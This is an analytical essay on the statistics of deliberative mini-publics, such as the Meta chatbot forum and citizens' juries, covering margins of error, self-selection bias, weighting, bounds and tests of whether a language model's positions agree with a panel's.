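The Meta forum had 1,545 participants, which suggests a margin of error of 2.5 points. But Chang and colleagues warn that the forum should be seen as four independent deliberations, because participants were recruited separately in each country. The table gives the margins for the national panels and for some groups within the US panel, before any correction for weighting or discussion.

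| Panel or group | Members | Simple margin, even split |
|---|---|---|
| All four countries | 1,545 | 2.5 points |
| Spain | 414 | 4.8 points |
| Germany | 402 | 4.9 points |
| United States | 393 | 4.9 points |
| Brazil | 336 | 5.3 points |
| US women | 198 | 7.0 points |
| US men | 187 | 7.2 points |
| US, aged 18 to 24 | 40 | 15.5 points |
| US, primary education or less | 11 | 29.5 points |

Pooling results from several countries can produce a precise average that hides large differences between them. After the discussions, 65.0% of Brazilians wanted chatbots to use data such as people's online activity to personalise their interactions, compared with 58.5% of Spaniards, 43.4% of Americans and 32.1% of Germans. Brazilians favoured the idea by more than three to one, while half of Germans opposed it. The average over all participants is 49.2%, with a simple margin of 2.5 points. This average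 also depends on how many people attended in each country, so Spain counts for more than Brazil.

The problem is greater in the first Meta forum, held in 2022. Goyal and colleagues report 6,342 participants from 32 countries, an average of 198 per country. The margin of error for the pooled sample would be 1.2 points, but for a national panel of average size it is 7.0 points.

Subgroups are even smaller. The US panel had only 40 people aged 18 to 24, as many as the median mini-public has in total. Chang and colleagues report that support for making chatbots for information predictable was about 30 to 40 percentage points lower among Spaniards with no more than primary education than among others. This group had only four people, 0.98% of the Spanish participants. Without weights, one person changing their mind would move the group's support by 25 points. If two of the four were in favour,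 the Wilson interval would run from 15% to 85%.

Some subgroup differences are well outside the margin of error. American men were about 20 points more supportive than women of letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots. The margin for a gap between two separate groups is √(a² + b²), where a and b are the groups' own margins, which gives 10.0 points here. An assumed weighting factor of 1.5 raises it to 12.2, still well below the gap. Shared discussion affects this comparison less, because men and women sat in the same rooms and much of any room effect cancels out.

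A researcher who searches many questions for gaps between groups will find some by chance. With 36 proposals and no real differences, about two gaps would exceed their margins of error on average. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room*, which covers a June 2023 event on democratic reform, includes separate results by gender and party. Anyone who uses such tables as value references for particular groups needs a margin for each group and should choose the comparisons before looking at the results.

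### Small juries and the 80% rule

By these standards, most citizens' juries are far too small to measure public opinion, though that is usually not their organisers' aim. *Sample Size for Mini-Publics* (Carson, 2017) explains why the newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that runs juries, moved to panels of about 40. The first American citizens' juries had 12 to 15 members, like a criminal jury, and decision-makers complained that this was too few to reflect the population.

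Carson writes that newDemocracy "makes no claims for statistical representation". It seeks a descriptive match, meaning people who look at the panel should see others like themselves, and finds that 35 to 43 members are enough. It also looks for common ground, with 80% to 90% of members supporting a recommendation.

Carson uses this high level of agreement to justify the sample size. A panel of 43 has a margin of error of 15 points when opinion is evenly split. If 80% of its members support a recommendation, subtracting 15 points leaves 65%, which is still a comfortable majority. For a jury on nuclear waste in South Australia, where a mistake would have been more serious, newDemocracy used a confidence level of 99% and a margin of 7 points, which requires about 340 members.

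This calculation holds up well for chance in the draw. With 43 members, the margin of error at 80% support is about 12 points, narrower than at an even split. Even with the assumed design effect of 2.175, it is less than 18 points, which leaves at least 62% in favour.

*How representative is it really?* (Redman, Spada and Peixoto, 2023) is a direct debate between the two sides of the argument. Kyle Redman of newDemocracy objects that the usual demand for at least 370 members assumes an evenly split vote, whereas his panels require 80% support. Spada and Peixoto reply that members' preferences are not fixed. Who is in the room affects what members hear, and therefore how they vote, so a high threshold in the final vote can't make up for a poor sample. Here too, they call for repeated assemblies or a larger sample.

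In their later article, Spada and Peixoto imagine a panel that lacks a group of people whose arguments would have persuaded everyone to choose option B. Without them, the panel votes for option A and easily meets the 80% threshold.

Suppose housebound people make up 3% of the population and have an important argument about companion chatbots that nobody else would think of. A random panel of 40 has a 30% chance (0.97⁴⁰) of including none of them. A panel of 393 will almost certainly include some, but about 74% of its ten-person rooms will have none. Members of those rooms will hear the argument only if it comes up in the briefing materials, in a plenary session or in a later room.

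Spada and Peixoto also argue that a high threshold favours the status quo, encourages shallow agreement and may discourage members who expect to be outvoted. They describe a European mini-public with a supermajority rule whose recommendations fitted comfortably with existing government plans. They present this as an anecdote, since the mini-public also had an acceptance rate below 2% and little time for discussion. They acknowledge that case studies have not shown that the threshold makes recommendations less radical.

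The 80% rule has further drawbacks for a value reference. In the OECD guidance that Spada and Peixoto quote, the test is whether members "would be fine with" a recommendation, which is weaker than preferring it. Members may also rewrite a proposal until enough of them can accept it, so the final vote measures how well the drafting succeeded as well as what members think about the issue. A threshold also removes the questions that divide members, where it is most useful to know whether a model leans to one side.

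The defence is of little use for deliberative polls in any case, because their members do not work towards agreement. None of the proposals in the Meta forum reached 80% support among US participants. The most popular, at 78.0%, was to let chatbots use past conversations if users are informed and can see and delete their chat history.

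## Checking and bounding the bias from people who did not take part

The margin of error does not include bias from people who did not take part, but researchers can work out how large that bias could be.

### How large the bias is

Let R be 1 for a person who takes part when invited and 0 for one who does not. Let G be 1 for a supporter of some proposal and 0 for an opponent. Support among the participants then differs from support in the population by

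bias = covariance of R and G / average of R.

The average of R is the participation rate. The covariance is the average of R × G minus the product of the averages of R and G, and it is positive when supporters take part more often than opponents. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives the formula from the definition of an average alone, so it holds for any sample, random or not.

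Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, half of whom are supporters. If 5% of the supporters and 3% of the opponents accept, the pool has 250 supporters and 150 opponents, so the participation rate is 0.04. R × G equals 1 only for the 250 supporters who accept, so its average is 0.025. The covariance is 0.025 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the bias is 0.005/0.04 = 0.125. Support is therefore 62.5% in the pool, compared with 50% among everyone invited.

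If the acceptance rates had been 50% and 30%, the pool would have been ten times as large, but support in it would still have been 62.5%. The bias depends on the ratio between the two rates, so a campaign that raises acceptance reduces the bias only if it brings the ratio closer to one.

The next table shows the results when organisers draw panels by lot from a large pool with this bias and calculate a simple 95% interval for each panel.

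| Members | Interval if 62.5% are in favour | Panels whose interval misses the true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 47.5% to 77.5% | 44% |
| 150 | 54.8% to 70.2% | 89% |
| 393 | 57.7% to 67.3% | over 99% |

An interval of this kind should miss the truth only 5% of the time. The central estimate from the panel of 40 is just as wrong as those from the other panels, and its interval misses less often only because it is wider.

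### Large biased samples

Meng rewrites the formula to separate the quality of a sample from its size. If f is the participation rate and ρ is the correlation between taking part and supporting the proposal, then

bias = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of opinion.

In the example, the correlation is only 0.051, which most people would consider negligible. But multiplying it by √(0.96/0.04), which is 4.9, and by the standard deviation, 0.5, again gives 0.125.

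Meng then asks how large a simple random sample would have the same average squared error. With opinion evenly split, a random sample of n people has an average squared error of 0.25/n. The squared bias in the example is 0.0156, so n is 16. The pool is therefore equivalent to a random sample of 16, whether it holds 400 people or 400,000. Drawing a panel from the pool adds chance error, which lowers the equivalent to 11.6 people for a panel of 40 and 14.5 for a panel of 150, so the 110 extra members raise it by only about three.

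This differs from the effective sample size used for weighted surveys. That measure accounts for the variance that weights add but not for any remaining bias (*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, 2026).

Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump at about −0.005. A survey with the same correlation that reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. A researcher who treated it as a random sample would calculate a tiny margin of error, and the true figure would be about 76 standard errors from the estimate. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for the way more data can make researchers more confident in a wrong answer.

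His formula also shows that an organiser's effort is best spent on reducing the correlation. At a given participation rate, reducing it by a fifth raises the effective sample size by more than half.

Nobody can estimate the correlation from the panel, because everyone on it took part. Pollsters can compare their figures with the result after an election, but there is no such result for what the population would think after deliberating, so researchers have to look for evidence among people who did not attend.

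### What a control group can detect

Researchers can use a control group to detect self-selection as well as the effect of the event, but what they can detect depends on when the organisers formed the group.

| Event | Controls | Finished the later survey | Step at which selection is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, US | 389 interested people, not invited | 238 (61%) | From interest to attendance |
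| America in One Room | 1,101 voters, set apart before anyone was invited | 844 (77%) | From first survey to attendance |
| Good Council | 305 volunteers, not chosen | 226 (74%) | From population to pool, using a separate survey of 1,002 people |

The Meta forum's organisers formed their control group after survey respondents had said whether they were interested. Only the 1,357 Americans who were interested could become invitees or controls, so the other 2,725 respondents are in neither group. If people who like chatbots were more likely to be interested, both groups would contain the same excess of them and would still match each other.

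Comparing participants with controls can reveal selection between interest and attendance, but it understates the difference because some controls would have attended if invited. If 40.6% of them would have, as among the invitees, the gap between participants and controls is only 59.4% of the gap between people who attend and people who stay away.

For America in One Room, NORC randomly assigned voters to the treatment and control groups before asking whether they were willing to attend. The control group therefore includes people who would not have gone to Dallas for the event. Researchers can compare the control group's first answers with the participants' to look for selection at the step where the number of people fell from 2,741 to 526.

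But this makes differences after the event harder to interpret, because the participants were all willing to come and many controls were not. The Center for Deliberative Democracy reports that after the discussions 74% of participants supported letting undocumented immigrants stay if they had lived peacefully in the country for years, and that participants supported this significantly more than controls did. Nobody had asked the participants this question beforehand, so some of the gap could have existed before they arrived in Dallas.

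For questions in both surveys, researchers can subtract the controls' change from the participants' change, which removes any constant difference between the groups. Bias remains if people willing to give up a weekend for politics would have changed their minds more than others anyway, for instance because they follow the news more closely.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, describes the event as a national field experiment, but random assignment decided who could be invited, not who attended. To take full advantage of the random assignment, the organisers would have had to question all 2,741 people again, including those who stayed at home. Even then, an 8-point effect on the 19.2% who attended would have moved the whole group's average by only 1.5 points. A simple comparison of support in groups of 2,741 and 1,101 people has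 a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so this fairer comparison would probably have missed the effect.

Controls also drop out. In Dallas, 523 of the 526 participants completed the final survey, but 257 of the 1,101 controls did not. If the missing controls were 10 points less supportive of a proposal than those who remained, the remaining group would overstate support by 2.3 points. In the US part of the Meta forum, where 151 of 389 controls were lost, the error would be 3.9 points. (The forum's opinion tables list 244 US controls, six more than its recruitment record.)

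### The Good Council experiment

*The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) most clearly separates self-selection from the effect of discussion. It compares the 50 members of an Austrian council that gave away €25 million with volunteers who were not drawn in the lottery, and compares both groups with a survey of the general population. Of the 1,374 volunteers not drawn, 305 agreed to be studied.

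The difference between members and unchosen volunteers estimates the effect of taking part, because both groups wanted to come. The difference between unchosen volunteers and the population estimates self-selection. The difference between members and the population combines the two. The researchers put every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Taking part | Self-selection | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
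| Knows the richest 1%'s share of wealth | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Wants wealth spread more equally | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Supports wealth and inheritance taxes | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Agrees with own group's most popular tax models | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Takes part in other political activities | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The first two columns don't add up exactly to the third because each comes from a separate regression. Disslbacher and colleagues needed regressions that adjusted for the characteristics used in the lottery's quotas, because the quotas left the unchosen volunteers more like the pool than like the council. Weighting the unchosen volunteers instead would have required extreme weights for the few who came from rare groups.

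Members learned a great deal and converged on a specific design for the taxes, with an allowance of €1 million. But taking part had no measurable effect on whether they supported such taxes at all. The volunteers had already scored 0.93 on that measure, compared with 0.76 for the population. The council's support for taxing wealth was therefore not the product of informed discussion, since nearly all of the difference from the public was there at the start.

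Quotas did not prevent this. The council closely matched the Austrian population on 35 social and attitudinal categories, and the self-selection estimates already adjust for characteristics such as age, education and income.

The experiment cannot show what the rest of the population would have thought after six weekends of discussion. The volunteers' support was so close to the maximum that it had little room to rise, whereas sceptics might have moved a long way in either direction. The estimates are also imprecise because the main analysis included only 38 members. The effect on support for the taxes could plausibly have been as large as 0.07 either way.

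The apparent fall in political activity disappeared when the researchers compared changes since the survey before the first meeting, because the members had been less active than the other volunteers from the beginning. The comparison groups also had gaps. More than three quarters of the unchosen volunteers did not join the study, and the population survey was not a random sample.

### Tests of attitudinal representativeness

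A panel has attitudinal representativeness if its members' opinions match the population's before the discussion begins. Chang and colleagues tested this for the Meta forum by comparing participants' and controls' first ratings of 36 proposals. The two groups differed significantly on one proposal in the United States, two in Spain, three in Brazil and 13 in Germany.

The American, Spanish and Brazilian results are close to the two that chance alone would produce, but the German one is not. German participants were more cautious about chatbots than the controls. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated romantic relationships with chatbots 3.77 on average, compared with 4.83 among controls. Chang and colleagues consider the German differences small because both groups were always on the same side of the scale. But this difference of 1.06 points is twice the 0.53 by which participants' ratings of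 the proposal rose after the discussions.

The US result is less reassuring than its single significant difference suggests, because gaps of up to 0.57 points between participants and controls were not significant. Given the dilution described above, a gap of that size could mean that people who attended differed from those who stayed away by almost a full point. That is more than any change in the US participants' ratings that Chang and colleagues attribute to the forum.

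Testing each proposal separately can also miss a small difference that appears across many of them. US participants gave lower ratings than controls to 26 of the 36 proposals and higher ratings to nine, with an average gap of about 0.2 points. This pattern could still be due to chance, since the same people answered every question and someone wary of one proposal is often wary of others. A single test of the average rating would be a sensible addition.

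Chang and colleagues claim that the results generalise to each country's population, citing the weighting and participants they call "highly representative". The comparison with controls can't support such a broad claim, because the controls came from the same interested minority as the participants.

Fishkin and Luskin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, defend the method with a better test, which compares the people who attended with everyone who answered the first survey but did not attend. In their experience, a few hundred participants are enough for this comparison, and important differences are nearly always statistically significant.

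Their point about numbers is reasonably sound. A gap in support of about 6.4 percentage points between the 393 Americans who completed the forum and the 575 invitees who did not would be statistically significant. Since non-completers made up 0.594 of the invitees, a gap of that size would bias the verdict by 0.594 × 6.4, or 3.8 points, relative to all the invitees. A comparison with the 2,725 uninterested respondents could also test the earlier step, if the first survey had asked them about the proposals.

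The test does not cover people who refused the first survey or never joined YouGov's panel. It also covers only opinions held before the discussion, while a verdict comes from opinions held after it. People who stay away might start with the same views as participants but respond differently to the arguments.

A smaller panel is also more likely to pass the test, because only large gaps will be significant. In the example with acceptance rates of 5% and 3%, more than half of the panels of 40 would have shown no significant difference from the true 50%. Organisers would do better to report the size of each gap with its margin of error, so that readers can see how large a difference the test cannot rule out.

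### What weights can correct

YouGov weighted the Meta forum's answers by a method called raking, which adjusts one characteristic at a time.

Suppose a panel of 100 has 30 young graduates, 10 young non-graduates, 30 older graduates and 30 older non-graduates. In the population, half the people are young and half are graduates. The panel has only 40 young people, so the first step multiplies their weights by 50/40 and those of the older people by 50/60. Graduates now count for 62.5 people. The second step reduces graduates' weights so that they count for 50, but the young then count for only 46.7. Repeating the two steps brings both totals to 50, with young graduates counting for about 32 people and young non-graduates for about 18.

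Inverse-probability weighting gives each participant a weight of 1/q, where q is the probability that such a person takes part. In the example with unequal acceptance, each supporter would have a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and each opponent 1/0.03 = 33.3. The 250 supporters in the pool would then count for 5,000 people in total, as would the 150 opponents, which recovers the true even split.

Researchers have to estimate q from characteristics such as age and education. If supporters accept at 5% and opponents at 3% within every age and education group, and each group is evenly split, everyone's estimated q is 4%. Everyone therefore gets a weight of 25, and support stays at 62.5%.

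For the US sample, YouGov combined the two approaches. It estimated each participant's probability of inclusion by comparing the sample with a large census survey, then raked the resulting weights. Both methods assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who take part hold the same opinions as those who do not. They also require every kind of person to have some chance of taking part, because weighting can only adjust the answers people gave.

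The assumption can fail badly in election surveys. For the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, YouGov chose 60,000 respondents to match a sample of American adults on characteristics such as gender and race. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, compared these respondents' preferences with the election results. Before any weighting, the typical error in Trump's share across the states was 13 points, and it was still 12 points among people confirmed to have voted. The estimate from the 4,222 respondents in Texas was only as accurate as one from a random sample of 19 people, and the equivalent random sample was no larger than 22 in any state.

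The survey's final weights removed most of this bias, but they used the election result itself. Chooi reduced the error to 5 points without that result, by assuming that the correlation between responding and supporting Trump was the same as in 2016. This method only works when there is an earlier election to learn from.

Some of the error may have nothing to do with who responded. *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that Meng's framework leaves out other kinds of survey error, such as false answers. Support for Trump may also be more closely linked to distrust of surveys than most opinions about chatbots are. The study is a reason to doubt that matching a YouGov sample on demographics is enough, but it does not show that the Meta forum had a bias of this size.

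Even perfect weights cannot supply the arguments that absent people would have made, a problem Spada and Peixoto raise. Suppose a group of ten includes one person who has never used a chatbot, when a representative group would include four. Weighting can make that person's survey answer count four times, but the other nine still heard from only one non-user.

Suppose each 10-point excess of supporters in the rooms makes every member 2 percentage points more likely to end up in favour, whatever their initial view. A pool with 12.5 points too many supporters would then raise that likelihood by 2.5 points. Weighting the answers to restore the correct initial balance would not remove this increase from the result.

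### Worst-case bounds

Researchers can calculate worst-case bounds without assuming anything about the people who did not take part. These bounds are the range a result could take if those people had all answered one way or all the other. Suppose 60% of the 393 US participants supported a proposal. The participants were 40.6% of the 968 people invited, so the supporters among them were 0.406 × 60%, or 24.4%, of all invitees. The other 59.4% of invitees were absent, so support among all 968 would be 24.4% if every absent invitee opposed the proposal and about 84% if they all supported it.

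For the 4,082 people YouGov surveyed, the same calculation gives a range of 6–96%. The missing people here include the interested people whom the organisers held back. If we assume that they would have attended at the same rate as the invitees and reached the same verdict, the range narrows only slightly, to 8–95%.

The width of the range equals the share of people who are missing, so a larger panel with the same participation rate would have an equally wide range. Weighting does not narrow it either. Dominitz and Manski (2024) show in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that knowing the respondents' age or education does not help if nothing is known about the people who did not respond.

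They apply the method to a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the other voters, Dominitz and Manski put the result at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. (Their figure is the square root of the largest possible average squared error, so it is not a 95% margin.)

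A verdict with bounds this wide can still be useful, since it is unlikely that everyone who stayed away would have opposed a proposal that 60% of participants supported. But the bounds show how much any narrower claim depends on assumptions about absent people, and those assumptions can be stated openly.

### Limiting the difference

A useful assumption is a limit on how far support among the absent people could differ from support among those who attended. The range is then

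verdict ± limit × share missing.

For the same 60% verdict, this gives:

| Largest difference allowed | 968 invited | 4,082 surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 57% to 63% | 55% to 65% |
| 10 points | 54% to 66% | 51% to 69% |
| 20 points | 48% to 72% | 42% to 78% |
| No limit | 24% to 84% | 6% to 96% |

A researcher can also calculate how large a gap in support between participants and absent people would erase the majority. Among the invitees, the absent people would have to be 10/0.594, or about 17 points, less supportive. Among everyone surveyed, 11 points would be enough.

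These ranges do not account for chance in the draw. A simple way to allow for it is to extend each end by the margin of error, which is 4.8 points for 60% support among 393 people. With a limit of 10 points, the range for everyone surveyed becomes 46% to 74%, so a majority is no longer certain.

The limit should depend on the question. Members of Luxembourg's climate assembly were 20 points more satisfied with the government than the public was, so a limit of 10 points would have been too low there. On a question with no obvious connection to why people volunteer, such as whether a chatbot's answers should be predictable, 5 or 10 points may be reasonable. Comparing attenders with absentees, as Fishkin and Luskin recommend, would help to set the limit, at least for people who answered the first survey.

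Sometimes the likely direction of the difference is also known. Dominitz and Manski consider the possibility that supporters of Joe Biden, the trailing candidate, were less likely to respond. If support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents, the estimate for him falls from 54.4% to 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. In the forum's case, people who did not use chatbots were generally more cautious and may have been less willing to attend. If the people who stayed away were between 0 and 20 points less supportive of a new freedom for chatbots, 60% support at the forum would imply 42% to 60% support among everyone surveyed.

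These calculations don't cover the people who never joined YouGov's panel, because nobody knows how many there were to recruit. Setting a limit on the ratio of supporters' to opponents' participation rates avoids this problem. In the original example, supporters were 5/3 times as likely to accept as opponents, so the odds of support in the pool (250 to 150) were 5/3 times the true odds. Dividing a panel's odds by the ratio therefore gives the odds in the population. A 60% verdict has odds of 1.5, so a ratio of only 1.5 would mean that true support was 50%. With the two-to-one ratio of the Good Council's volunteers, true support would be 43%.

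When the verdict is taken after discussion, all these limits apply to what absent people would have thought had they attended. The gap between their views and those of participants might shrink during discussion, as the gap between chatbot users and non-users at the forum generally did. It could also grow if the people who stay away are those the arguments would have persuaded least. Surveys of people who did not attend can measure only the gap before discussion, so the limit on the gap afterwards remains a judgement.

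## Testing whether a model agrees with a panel

A researcher can compare a panel's verdict, taking into account its margin of error, with a model's position, meaning the model's answer on the same scale. For a yes-or-no question, the position could be the share of repeated runs in which the model supports the proposal. For a rating question, it could be the model's average rating.

Saying that a model agrees with a panel can mean that it sides with the panel's majority, matches the panel's position, comes closer to that position than another model does, or gives answers that rise and fall with the panel's across questions. Each claim needs its own test, and a panel large enough for one test may be far too small for another. All the tests use the panel to estimate what the population would think after deliberating. They account for random variation in who is drawn, but not for bias from people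 who did not take part, which must be bounded separately.

### Siding with the majority

The simplest score counts the questions on which a model picks the same side as most of the panel. But the panel's majority can differ from the public's by chance. Suppose 55% of the public supports a proposal and everyone takes a side. With 40 members chosen by lot, the share in favour has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/40), or 7.9 percentage points. Most of the panel will oppose the proposal if that share falls more than 5 points below 55%. Five points is 0.64 standard errors, so the chance of this is about 26%.

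| Members | Wrong majority, true support 52% | True support 55% | True support 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 34% | 16% | 2% |
| 150 | 31% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 393 | 21% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 393, effective sample size 181 | 30% | 9% | 0.3% |

The effective sample size of 181 comes from the design effect of about 2.2 assumed earlier for weighting and group discussion.

Because of these errors, even a model that always took the population's side would have an expected score below 100%. If true support was 55% on every question, its expected score against panels of 40 would be 74%. With equal numbers of questions at 52%, 55% and 60%, it would score about 75% against panels of 40 and 92% against panels of 393.

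The errors also shrink the differences between models. If a model picks the population's side with probability a, the panel picks the wrong side with probability w, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two agree with probability

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w.

When w is 26%, a perfect model scores 74% and a model that is right 80% of the time scores 64%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy appears as a 10-point difference in score.

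A score well above the ceiling is a warning sign. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which concerns programs that label emotions, always treats such a score as a sign that the ceiling was too low, the test answers leaked, or the model was scored by a different procedure, and never as superhuman performance. Leaks are possible with mini-publics because organisers publish the results. A model that had learned a panel's results in training would also reproduce the panel's chance errors.

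A claim that a model agrees with the population's majority on a single question requires a panel interval that excludes 50%. Dropping every question that fails this test would remove the questions on which people are divided, which is also the drawback of the 80% rule. Comparing the model's position with the panel's, rather than checking whether they fall on the same side, allows those questions to be kept.

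### Matching the panel's position

Finding no significant difference between the model's position and the panel's does not show that they agree, because the smaller the panel, the less likely the test is to detect a difference. Tests of attitudinal representativeness have the same problem. If a panel of 40 splits evenly, a model's position anywhere between about 35% and 65% does not differ significantly from the panel's, so almost any moderate model would pass.

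Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one.

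An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then tries to reject two possibilities, that the panel's true position is at least Δ below the model's and that it is at least Δ above. For a panel with mean rating M and standard deviation s, and a model with rating μ, the two statistics are

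t₁ = (M − μ + Δ)/(s/√n) and t₂ = (M − μ − Δ)/(s/√n).

With a few hundred members, the positions are equivalent at the 5% level if t₁ is at least 1.645 and t₂ is at most −1.645. This is the same as the 90% confidence interval for the difference lying between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

Suppose the verdict is 58% in favour and the model's position is 60%.

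| Members | 90% interval for panel minus model | Equivalent within 5 points? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −14.8 to 10.8 | No | No |
| 393 | −6.1 to 2.1 | No | Yes |
| 393, effective sample size 181 | −8.0 to 4.0 | No | Yes |

None of these panels differs significantly from the model, but only the larger one can support a claim of agreement, and only with the wider margin. The 40-member result is inconclusive because it shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

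Two positions can also be significantly different and equivalent at once. If 393 members give a mean rating of 6.4 with a standard deviation of 3, and the model's rating is 6.0, the difference of 0.4 is 2.6 standard errors from zero, which is significant. With a margin of one point, however, t₁ is 9.3 and t₂ is −4.0, so the difference is smaller than a point and the positions are equivalent. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four of 12 models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 percentage points, well inside the margin of 10.

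Whether a model counts as agreeing with a panel depends on the margin, which is the largest difference still treated as agreement. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing it. They advise researchers to state the margin prominently and justify it by the consequences of acting on the result. Drug regulators have a standard margin: the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the new drug's blood levels to the old drug's must fall between 0.80 and 1.25. Nobody has set such a standard for mini-publics. One defensible choice would be the smallest difference that would lead a developer to change the model. Another would be the typical difference between two well-run panels on the same question, if anyone had measured it.

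When researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that they have enough participants to detect. This works badly for a value reference because the margin grows as the panel shrinks. With a panel of 40, the margin would be about 23 points, which is too wide for "agreement" to mean much.

Margins can also be unrealistically narrow. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets out the same test for comparing effects in simulated and human answers, and gives 0.01 as a typical margin for answers between 0 and 1. For a share in favour, that is one percentage point. Even if the model's position were exactly right, the panel would need about 21,000 members for the model to have an 80% chance of passing.

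A model can be equivalent to a panel and still take the minority's side. With a margin of 10 points and a large enough panel, a model at 46% can be equivalent to a panel at 54%. A researcher who wants to claim both equivalence and agreement with the majority has to test for each.

### Choosing the closer of two models

Developers often want to know which of two models is closer to the public, rather than whether either is close enough. Suppose model A's position is 60%, model B's is 66%, and the panel's verdict is 58%. If V is the population's true position, the difference between the models' squared errors is

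(60 − V)² − (66 − V)² = 12 × (V − 63).

This is negative, meaning A is closer, when V is below 63%, the midpoint between the two models. The panel's result supports the claim that A is closer only if its 95% interval excludes 63%.

With 393 members and no correction, the interval runs from 53.1% to 62.9%, which just excludes 63%, the midpoint between A and B. With an effective sample size of 181, it runs from 50.8% to 65.2% and includes the midpoint, so the ranking is uncertain even though A is 2 points from the verdict and B is 8 points away. If self-selection bias had lowered the panel's support by more than 5 points, the corrected verdict would be closer to B.

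Testing each model separately can mislead about which is closer to the panel. In the example, B's 66% lies outside even the wider interval and A's 60% lies inside it, so B differs significantly from the panel and A does not. But the interval also includes 64%, and if that were the panel's true position, B would be closer.

With many questions, the researcher can calculate the difference between the two models' squared errors on each question and average the results. The panel's sampling error adds the same expected amount to both models' squared errors, so it doesn't bias the average difference, but it does make that average less precise.

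*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison for language models generally, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The paper also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with the same correlation, detecting a difference of 3 points with 80% probability takes about 727 independent questions. (The paper's figure is 969, because of an error in calculating the variance.) With 65 questions, the smallest difference detectable with the same probability is about 10 points.

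### Moving together across questions

A researcher can also test whether a model favours the same proposals that gained support among the panel, or changes its users' views on those same proposals. The usual measure is the correlation across questions, which ignores constant differences. A model that is 15 points more permissive than the panel on every question can therefore still have a correlation of 1.

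Sampling error pulls this correlation towards zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman's attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of panel × reliability of model).

Reliability is the share of the variation between questions that is real rather than due to chance. Suppose the true shifts in opinion have a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and individual members' changes have a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the real shifts is 0.09, and the error variance for a panel of n members is 9/n. The panel's reliability is therefore

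0.09/(0.09 + 9/n) = n/(n + 100).

If the model's results contain no error at all, the highest correlation it can expect is the square root of this figure.

| Members | Reliability of the panel's shifts | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 393 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

*A standard for test reliability in group research* observes that raising reliability above 0.80 has a limited effect. Increasing the panel from 393 members to 1,000 raises the ceiling by just 0.06.

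A study of a chatbot's influence also has sampling error. If 100 users discuss each question and their opinions vary as much as the panel's, the chatbot's results have a reliability of 0.50. With a panel of 393, which has a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.7 would then appear as 0.7 × √(0.80 × 0.50), or about 0.44. Hewitt and colleagues note that this kind of error probably makes their correlations too low.

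A low correlation is therefore hard to interpret without a ceiling, which is the highest correlation possible given the noise in people's ratings. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a program's judgements of how safe streets look had a correlation of only 0.262 with people's ratings. That was about 35% of the ceiling, which is still poor but not as poor as 0.262 appears on its own. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, recommends that every benchmark include a ceiling from comparing people with other people, and a few simple statistical baselines that use no language model.

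Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, show how to estimate such a ceiling. Before a 2026 survey of Baltimore residents began, they registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions. Afterwards, they repeatedly split the 1,161 respondents at random into two halves and compared the halves' rankings of the questions. For average answers, the halves correlated at 0.98 and the model's predictions correlated with the survey at 0.71, so nearly all of the model's shortfall was its own error. For differences between conservatives and liberals, the halves correlated at only 0.35, so the model's correlation of 0.08 is weak evidence of failure.

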